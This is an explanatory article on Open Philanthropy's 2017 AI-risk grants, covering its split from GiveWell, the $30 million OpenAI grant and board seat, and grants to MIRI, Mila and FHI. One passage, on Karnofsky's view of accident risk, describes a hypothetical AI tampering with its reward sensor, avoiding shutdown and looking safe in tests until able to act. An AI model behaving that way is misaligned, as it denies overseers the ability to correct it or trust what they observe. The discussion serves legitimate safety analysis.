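# Open Philanthropy in 2017: the OpenAI grant, support for MIRI, Mila and FHI, and the split from GiveWell

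## The split from GiveWell and the 2017 budget for AI risk

Open Philanthropy is an organisation in San Francisco that studies where large donors could do the most good and recommends grants for them to make. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. In 2017 the organisation was called the Open Philanthropy Project, and by December 2025 it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

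In June 2017 Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell, the charity evaluator where it had developed. The same year it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, in return for a partnership and a board seat. It also announced smaller grants to three research groups with their own approaches to making advanced AI safe: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal (Mila), and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

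Holden Karnofsky, who took the OpenAI board seat, was Open Philanthropy's executive director. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI, was the only staff member who worked on it full time. He had previously worked at FHI and been a research associate at MIRI. Nick Beckstead divided his time between AI and grants to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Helen Toner spent part of her time on AI and investigated several of the AI policy grants.

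### Growing up inside GiveWell

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. It publishes a short list of charities backed by strong evidence, which donors of all sizes use to decide where to give. In 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, an arm that could consider any kind of giving in any field, with Tuna and Moskovitz as partners. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 but stayed part of GiveWell, as Karnofsky recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017).

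The two sides chose grants differently from the start. GiveWell wanted evidence that a programme worked at a known cost and could grow. GiveWell Labs looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and accepted that many of its grants would fail. Karnofsky calls this "hits-based giving". He explained it in a talk in San Francisco on 6 June 2017, days after the split (transcript in GiveWell, 2017). A funder might make ten grants, see nine fail, and still have spent its money well if the tenth does enough good. One of his examples was the Green Revolution in agriculture, which grew out of research that the Rockefeller Foundation funded when nobody could have proved it would work. Asked whether this kind of giving does more good than GiveWell's, he said he did not know, because the failures are too hard to find and count.

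Decisions rested heavily on individual judgement. Each cause's program officer proposed its grants, and Karnofsky and Tuna gave final approval. They wanted about half of an officer's grant money to go to grants that convinced them personally, another 40% to grants whose case they could imagine accepting if they knew more, and the last 10% to grants that made no sense to them but that they would approve anyway.

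By 2016 most staff who worked on giving recommendations belonged, in practice, to either GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy's recommendations had also grown, from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. He had hoped to complete a separation by the end of 2016, but it proved more complicated than he expected.

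### The terms of the split

GiveWell planned to sell Open Philanthropy's assets, including intellectual property, to a new company that three of GiveWell's own board members expected to help run. Tuna would fund and manage the company, Karnofsky would manage and work for it, and Hassenfeld would manage and advise it. Because of this conflict of interest, GiveWell gave the negotiation to a sub-committee of four other directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, and hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm. On 25 April 2017 the directors without a conflict voted unanimously for the main terms. The price was $2.65 million, which the board judged to be fair market value. The sale closed on 31 May, and GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were separate organisations from 1 June.

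Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the new company. About nine others stayed with GiveWell but did some work for Open Philanthropy, and they tracked their hours so that each organisation paid its share. Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's only executive director, still spent 10–20% of his time on Open Philanthropy. The two organisations continued to share an office on a lease that ran to March 2019. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld joined Open Philanthropy's board of managers alongside Tuna, Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, who led its work on US policy.

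Tuna is still on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld is still on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell's page about the relationship (GiveWell, 2017; last updated in December 2025). The two organizations have separate staff and finances, and support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures for GiveWell's operations is capped at 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses.

Karnofsky wrote that if GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had met for the first time in 2017, they would not have chosen to merge. Because GiveWell was known for heavily evidence-backed giving, some people misunderstood what Open Philanthropy was looking for. He also did not want Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work" to damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and relatively uncontroversial. With separate brands and finances, a donor could support one without endorsing the other. GiveWell also wanted a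 clearer brand, and it assured its donors that Good Ventures did not plan to cut its support for GiveWell.

### Why a company

Open Philanthropy could have become a private foundation, which would have given a tax deduction to anyone who paid its running costs. It chose to be a limited liability company (LLC) because foundation status would have restricted the staff time it could spend on opportunities outside 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. It had already recommended a few of these, including an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and support for housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, a group in a different tax category. As an LLC, it could also recommend political contributions. Karnofsky gave the example of money for district attorney candidates who favour criminal justice reform.

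The LLC structure meant losing the tax deduction on running expenses. It also meant less disclosure, because an LLC does not file the tax forms that nonprofits file. Karnofsky promised to keep publishing the reasons for major decisions and many grants. He also pledged any profits from the first three years to GiveWell's top charities, though he expected none.

The LLC employs the people who investigate grants but does not pay the grants itself. It sends its recommendations to Good Ventures or to a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor directs gifts), which makes the payment and files its own tax forms. This is why Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" a grant. The OpenAI grant did not require the new legal form, since OpenAI was a nonprofit and Open Philanthropy had announced the grant while it was still part of GiveWell.

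### Trust on loan

The announcement had already drawn a long criticism from Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee. His *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, published on 21 April 2017, four days before the board's vote, compared the growth of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to a confidence game. He meant an arrangement in which people cite the trust they have already received as a reason to receive more, while nobody checks what came of it. He added that such arrangements need not be dishonest or even bad.

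Hoffman drew his evidence from GiveWell's record. GiveWell measured its impact by visits to its website and the money it moved to charities, both of which reflect how much people trust it. Its figures for lives saved were predictions, and as far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had tested them. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity that worked on immunisation logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. It later doubted that conclusion, but it published no study of the long-run results and still counted the money sent to VillageReach towards its impact.

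Hoffman then described three stages, each requiring more confidence than the last. To pick among existing charities, a funder has to judge better than other donors. To plan new programmes with grantees, it has to judge as well as a charity's founder might. A funder that buys a board seat at OpenAI is claiming to know better than the people who run OpenAI. He called GiveWell's credibility "a sort of loan" and said each stage borrowed more against it. He did not call the grant unreasonable in itself, but he advised outsiders to wait for results before entrusting Open Philanthropy with anything more. He was especially unhappy about EA Funds, a new product that let small donors delegate their giving decisions to managers, all of whom worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

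In the comments under *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, one reader replied that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning, so that anyone could judge whether it decided better than they would themselves. Hoffman answered that making an audit easy for others is not the same as carrying one out. Another commenter defended GiveWell's decision not to track malaria rates where a recommended charity handed out bed nets, arguing that raw trends cannot overturn randomised trials. That defence is fair for bed nets but doesn't apply to the AI grants, which had no trials behind them.

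The split answers only part of Hoffman's criticism. GiveWell had been planning it for more than a year, so it was not a response to him. The separation made it harder to mistake GiveWell's name for a guarantee of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Karnofsky's wish to shield GiveWell's reputation implies that the reputation of one had affected the other. But a change in legal structure could not make up for the fact that nobody has checked the grants' results. Hoffman's account fits some donors better than others. Tuna had joined GiveWell's board before GiveWell Labs existed and approved grants herself, so she hardly depended on GiveWell's brand. The small donors whom EA Funds courted were more likely to rely on it.

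Karnofsky told GiveWell's audience in June that Open Philanthropy staff checked their own judgment by attaching forecasts with probabilities to each proposed grant, to be scored some years later. For AI, they were to forecast how many people would be working on safety, how many papers would appear, and how good Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the papers were. These are intermediate measures, and some of the advisers worked at the labs whose research they would be judging, including OpenAI. Hoffman's complaint about missing outcomes therefore mostly stands for AI. By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had finished an internal review of its AI grants, but it said only that it might publish a summary later.

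### The bet on a field

Karnofsky made the case for spending on AI in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His argument centered on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more with high robustness, meaning he held the lower figure more firmly.

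Karnofsky expected AI to do good on balance but singled out two dangers. One was misuse by authoritarians, terrorists or others who want power. The other was accidents, in which a system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down rather than the one they meant. For example, a system can learn to play an Atari game well by maximising a reward signal, in this case the score. A far more capable system acting in the world could find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to avoid being switched off. It might look safe in every test only because it had not yet learned enough to try this. He did not think such a catastrophe was likely overall, but the stakes made even a modest chance important to him.

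Tractability had long been his main reservation, since safety research done in 2016 may be useless if future AI works quite differently from the AI of that time. He changed his mind partly because that objection is weaker if transformative AI comes within 20 years, and partly because conversations with researchers had turned up problems people could start on. As for how neglected the field was, he knew of one private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk, whose attention and money were going into OpenAI.

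Open Philanthropy tested these views on AI researchers outside its own circle. It asked for 35 conversations, held 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Karnofsky reported this himself, and listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations. He also feared that publicity about AI risk could provoke premature regulation.

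In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey (2017) explained how Open Philanthropy would respond to the risks. He asked listeners to picture two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat unexpectedly, and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, professional fields have existed for years, with good people who criticise one another's work. He argued that the second world has better prospects whatever form the technology takes, so Open Philanthropy would try to build those fields. This approach also had a practical advantage, because a funder can at least measure how a field grows, but nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped. He admitted that growth might be the wrong thing to aim for.

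He had in mind two fields at very different stages. Research on misalignment, the failure of AI systems to do reliably what their operators want, already had a natural home in university machine learning departments. But established professors had other interests, and students would not risk a career on a topic that no professor worked on, so Open Philanthropy funded professors and planned a fellowship for PhD students at the same time. The other field would study strategy, meaning how governments and companies should act as AI advances and how to avoid a race between them. It had no academic home, and Dewey said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build it.

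History didn't offer much guidance either. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had written a report on philanthropists who tried to build academic fields. At the GiveWell event, Karnofsky said it showed plenty of cases where growth followed heavy spending, but no way to tell which spending had caused it. Funding universities also left out industry, where many of the best researchers worked. Open Philanthropy could make a grant to OpenAI, though not to Google Brain.

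### Where the money went

The totals for the two years come from Open Philanthropy's annual reviews. Karnofsky wrote the second, *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

| Year | Total recommended for AI risk | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $11 million | $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; $2.4 million for Mila; about $2 million for FHI; $500,000 for MIRI |
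| 2017 | about $40 million | $30 million for OpenAI; $6.5 million for three technical grants (MIRI, Berkeley AI Research, and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford) |

The OpenAI grant accounts for three-quarters of the 2017 figure. Without it, the total would have been about $10 million, slightly less than the year before. The grant moved AI ahead of criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, which received about $20 million each, but GiveWell's top charities and incubation grants still received far more, about $90 million.

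The Mila and FHI grants appear under 2016, although Open Philanthropy published both in 2017. The annual totals count a grant in the year Karnofsky and Tuna approved it, and the paperwork and public write-up often followed months later. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), for instance, is dated July 2017. Adding the Mila and FHI grants to the $40 million would count them twice.

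The largest of the three technical grants went to MIRI and was worth $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2017). "General support" means that the grantee may spend the money on any part of its work. The other two grants paid university professors for a fixed share of their time. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley each planned to spend about a fifth of their time, with four graduate students, studying how a badly specified objective makes robots misbehave. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* lists their grant as $1,450,016 over four years.

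Liang's grant of $1,337,600 also ran for four years and came with a similar commitment of time and about three graduate students. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, a $25,000 planning grant had first paid for the time Liang spent discussing the proposal. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but it left the agenda open. It did so partly because Liang had once changed Dewey's mind about a line of research that Dewey had doubted. Open Philanthropy wanted these grants to produce young researchers and an established field as well as technical results, which fits the strategy Dewey described.

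The rest of the year's AI money, about $3.5 million, went to smaller grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $403,890, mainly to hire contractors and part-time staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, this was because universities find it hard to spend money flexibly on such help. Two of the grants funded policy work. One provided $1,536,222 for Edward Parson and Richard Re to hire two fellows for three years and hold meetings on the governance of advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*). The other provided $299,320 for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who planned to do part of the research at FHI (Good Ventures, *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*).

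Together those two policy grants come to about $1.8 million, less than 5% of the year's total. A further $260,000 paid for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to finish a manuscript on technological risk and discuss it with military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under global catastrophic risks in general because it covered biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. The manuscript became the report *Technology Roulette*, and a larger grant followed in 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

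## The case Open Philanthropy made for funding OpenAI

The OpenAI grant differed from the year's other AI grants in both structure and size. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that it had recommended $10 million a year for three years. The grant was all general support, so OpenAI could also spend it on research into more capable AI, which made up most of its work. As a director of OpenAI, Karnofsky would oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member, whom Open Philanthropy did not name.

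OpenAI was still a nonprofit and less than two years old. Its mission was to build safe AI and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The reasoning below comes from Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before it went online.

### Why work with a developer

Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation in industry that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought such organisations would probably be essential to reducing the risks. If industry pulled ahead of universities, leading laboratories would increasingly be the places where people could do technical AI safety research well. Safety work would also gain standing if a respected laboratory took it seriously. If transformative AI ever looked close, the leading developers would help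 shape discussion of policy and strategy.

Few organisations fitted the description. Relying largely on its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. It thought a smaller company, Vicarious, might also qualify, but Vicarious published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident. DeepMind was an unlikely candidate for a grant because it was a subsidiary of Google.

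Open Philanthropy then argued that being close to such a laboratory was likely to be one of its most effective ways to increase the amount of safety work. Some of the increase would come inside OpenAI, and the rest would come elsewhere as the subject gained legitimacy and career prospects in it improved. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn from regular contact how AI research was developing and which interventions were likely to help. It hoped to form relationships with leading researchers that would be useful for its other grants.

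All of these benefits depend on the relationship, which is why Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Good Ventures gave the same reasoning in its own short notice. Open Philanthropy also expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own". OpenAI's leaders seemed to share the funder's values, including its concern about the risks of advanced AI, so unrestricted money would probably do some good. That alone is a weak reason to give $30 million to a laboratory whose main business was advancing AI, so the case also needed the benefits of the partnership. By Open Philanthropy's own account, then, the grant should be judged mainly by what the partnership changed at OpenAI and what the funder learned from it.

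### Why $30 million

Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why this grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" and offered five notes instead. In the first, it applied hits-based giving to a cause it considered outstanding.

Much of the argument depends on the next note, which concerned timing. Open Philanthropy thought its AI work would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than groups that tried to reduce risk without advancing the technology themselves. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. If, for illustration, "fairly likely" means 50%, the scenario that justified the grant had a probability of at least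 5%. A funder that practises hits-based giving can accept those odds, but they cover only the chance that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important. Open Philanthropy did not quantify how much difference one director could make if it was.

Another part of Open Philanthropy's case was that it found it very hard to predict or plan more than ten years ahead. A grant for one line of research is useful only if that research turns out to be relevant, whereas a working relationship with a leading laboratory could help with whatever problem came up. Open Philanthropy was trying to build a field for the same reason, and OpenAI's importance to AI research as a whole made the partnership a good opportunity for that work too.

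In its last note, Open Philanthropy said it is often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share in this case because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Open Philanthropy added that this was less true of its other grantees in the field. Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known backer, donated $38 million in its early years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, so the grant was close in size to his gifts. OpenAI's other funding doesn't explain why the partnership needed $30 million rather than a smaller sum, and Open Philanthropy did not describe how the two sides arrived at the figure.

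### How the deal arose, and what Karnofsky planned to do

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, which combined general support with a formal role in governance. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leadership, and consulted their own technical advisers and several other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety-focused groups.

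Open Philanthropy had initially disagreed with OpenAI about how to reduce the risks from AI. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them. It still expected some in future because the two organisations had started from different assumptions.

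Open Philanthropy counted those differences in the grant's favour. It expected shared values, different starting assumptions and uncertainty on both sides to make for productive discussion. It also helped that both organisations were in San Francisco and that some of their people already knew each other. This was somewhat reasonable, because Karnofsky had the most room to influence leaders who shared some of his concerns but disagreed with him on other things. But the argument depended on the shared values lasting when the two sides' interests diverged, which was untested in 2017.

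Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to press for alignment research where there was promising work to do. He also wanted intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might raise and a focus on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups concerned about AI risk, such as FHI.

Little is public about how Karnofsky used his board seat. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, a commenter who had talked to him and reread some of the correspondence from 2016 wrote that he had kept room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. The discussion also includes an account of how the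 seat came about, in which Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal, rather than selling a seat to close a deal. These recollections are second-hand and include no example of a decision that Karnofsky's presence changed.

### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

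Open Philanthropy based its judgement that OpenAI was one of the two best-placed laboratories "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, and it consulted them again while it investigated the grant. It did not say how many advisers it had asked, or whether it had discounted the opinions of the two who worked at OpenAI. The judgement seemed reasonable, since few people would have left OpenAI off a list of leading laboratories in 2017. Whether OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values was a much more personal assessment, and the friendships could have helped or misled Open Philanthropy in making it.

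Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* dates the change to August 2017 and explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy removed most of the old disclosures from its website but kept a few, including the OpenAI one, that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant.

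### The board seat, 2017 to 2021

Karnofsky sat on the board for more than four years. The fullest record of its membership is Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages. At the end of 2017, the six directors were Karnofsky, Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer. Clark left within weeks, and Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said Musk was leaving to avoid a future conflict with the AI work at Tesla, his car company. That left four directors, including Karnofsky, whose share of the board's vote was never as large again.

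In March 2019, OpenAI, which he helped to oversee, announced that it had created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money (OpenAI 2019). It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, mainly in computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the original nonprofit.

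The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which had to put OpenAI's charter ahead of its investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. By then the board had eight members, and Karnofsky was one of the five who did not work for OpenAI. Two years after Open Philanthropy obtained its seat on a charity's board, that board controlled a company open to private investors. On paper, this made the seat more valuable. But the directors now had to restrain a business whose investors hoped for large returns, a task Open Philanthropy had not discussed when it made the case for the grant.

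Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother Dario start Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. His relationships with both siblings had been disclosed in 2017. The exact date of the resignation is unknown because nobody announced it at the time, but OpenAI removed his name from its website between October and November.

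OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining its board. Toner had left Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre's launch with a five-year grant, which Karnofsky described in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* as its largest AI recommendation of 2018. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to replace him on the board. That is plausible given her background and the timing, but OpenAI did not say who had proposed her.

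It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy still had any right to fill the seat. Loeber thought the seat appeared permanent. A reader replied that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could nominate a successor but not impose one. Open Philanthropy had published a three-year term for the money but had not given one for the seat. Karnofsky later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of the grant was a board seat "for a few years", to help with governance at a crucial early time. His wording fits the reader's version better than Loeber's. Toner was still a director in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman.

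Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until he left in 2021. He returned in September 2026 as a director of the nonprofit, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He sits on the safety and security committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to the foundation, he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### The promised review

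In March 2017 Open Philanthropy also set out how it would judge the grant. It planned to review informally each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how far OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy agreed on the main issues about risk.

Open Philanthropy would review the grant more thoroughly at the end of the three years, when it considered whether to renew. It would assess whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Either could count in favour of renewal, so OpenAI might have qualified without being such a force if Karnofsky's presence was moving it in that direction.

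Within a year, Open Philanthropy had changed its general approach to reviewing grants. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it no longer planned to carry out or publish the detailed follow-up it had first intended. It had learned little from tracking each grant closely, because it expected many to fail through bad luck alone. Staff would instead call grantees about every six months and keep internal records of what they learned. Anyone who proposed a renewal would still have to answer the questions from the original investigation and score the predictions made then. Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing results that were especially informative, such as those with unusually clear lessons or impact.

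This reasoning suits a portfolio of many small bets better than it suits the OpenAI grant, because the grant made up most of a year's AI spending and came with specific, answerable questions. Karnofsky was best placed to answer the first of them, and he also ran the organisation that would do the review.

Open Philanthropy appears never to have renewed the grant or published a review of it. By 2020, when the three years ended, another $10 million a year would have made little difference to a laboratory planning to spend billions. Staff may well have held the informal reviews, and may have recorded their answers to the three questions, but outsiders have not seen them.

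## Three other routes: MIRI, Mila and the Future of Humanity Institute

The other three grants went to groups that did not plan to build transformative AI themselves. MIRI's researchers did mathematics outside the university system. Yoshua Bengio's group at Mila was one of the leading academic centres for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. FHI's scholars at Oxford studied how the world should handle technologies that could destroy it. Open Philanthropy published its doubts about all three with the grants, so readers can compare those doubts with what happened.

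### MIRI and the 2016 review

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. By 2016 its main programme was "Agent Foundations", an attempt to give a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI's leaders thought that without such an account, developers would make design mistakes they could not later undo.

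Open Philanthropy found this work hard to judge, so in 2016 it organised a review of five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Eight outside academics and several technical advisers took part, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. With one notable exception, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the period that mattered most in the case for the OpenAI grant.

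MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without time for much more discussion. That prediction offers little evidence about the quality of the work, because it would come true whether the reviewers had misunderstood good work or correctly judged weak work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, in August 2016 according to Good Ventures, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research but was unsure of its verdict. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were interested. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk at all.

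Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger case for the research that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### Logical induction

The larger grant came sooner than that, in October 2017, largely because of one mathematics paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute.

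Ordinary probability theory handles this badly. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not done the calculation needs a lower probability, which the theory does not provide.

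Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. Their imaginary market has a share for every statement in a formal language. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a slow process publishes more proved theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. The prices count as a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

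Suppose the market keeps pricing the statement "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits that nobody has computed, although about one digit in ten turns out to be a 7. A trader could sell shares at 30 cents and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, the trader could limit its risk while its profits grew forever. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could do the same by buying. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

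Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices. They required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot make a profitable bet. Continuity also lets the market price paradoxical statements, such as one that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. That statement would have no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling.

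Many attractive properties follow from this one rule. In the long run, for example, a logical inductor's beliefs are consistent, and it learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. But the algorithm is very inefficient, and most of the guarantees give little indication of how soon they take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One expert could therefore admire the result while others doubted that it would make AI safer.

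### Paying for a "nontrivial chance"

During the 2016 review, MIRI described an early version of logical induction to Dewey and Christiano but asked them to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. After the review, Open Philanthropy received a very positive assessment from a highly regarded machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. It had never found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other AI grants, and it worried less that a larger grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

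MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the $3.75 million grant, or $1.25 million a year, was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to pay no more than half.

One enthusiastic review is weak evidence, since a funder that keeps asking experts will eventually find one who likes the work. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on that basis alone, and most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It concluded only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One very good reviewer's opinion can support a claim that modest. But many clever and unusual research programmes could meet the same standard, so the argument needs some numbers and a comparison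 with other uses of the money.

Dewey had given both earlier in 2017, in a public assessment of the part of MIRI's agenda that includes logical induction. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research was done. Allowing for other research, he cut the figure to about 10%, still assuming that the work matured. If the chance of it maturing were also 10%, for example, the overall chance would be 1%, and any single grant would be responsible for only part of that.

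That could still justify a few million dollars for a funder that thinks the stakes are enormous. But Dewey was more enthusiastic about other technical research, which would draw more machine learning researchers into the field. MIRI's advantages were that few others would pay for its work and that it could use money straight away. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand. The October grant implied a budget of about $2.5 million a year, up from roughly $2 million in 2016, so the grant stayed fairly close to his advice.

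Dewey and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, disagreed about whether this kind of theory helps engineers. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and thought there was about a 75% chance that this would look like the better route. Soares replied that the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had been useful in practice, and that small early mistakes can have serious consequences. For example, he said, a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text still causes security holes.

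Soares also said he expected a better understanding of logical uncertainty to help with many failures at once, rather than prevent one particular disaster, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about mathematics as well as facts. Dewey found this confusing, because Soares had said that MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee.

Dewey had the stronger argument in this exchange. Soares showed that basic theory can be useful, which Dewey had not denied, but he gave no example of the narrower kind Dewey asked for. Later AI systems also learned from human text and human feedback, which is much closer to what Dewey had in mind. It is not yet known whether that will be enough to keep far more capable systems safe.

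### What MIRI did next

By the time of the larger grant, MIRI was moving on to other work. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had started writing software in 2017 to test its ideas. It hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections. MIRI would also keep most of its new results private by default.

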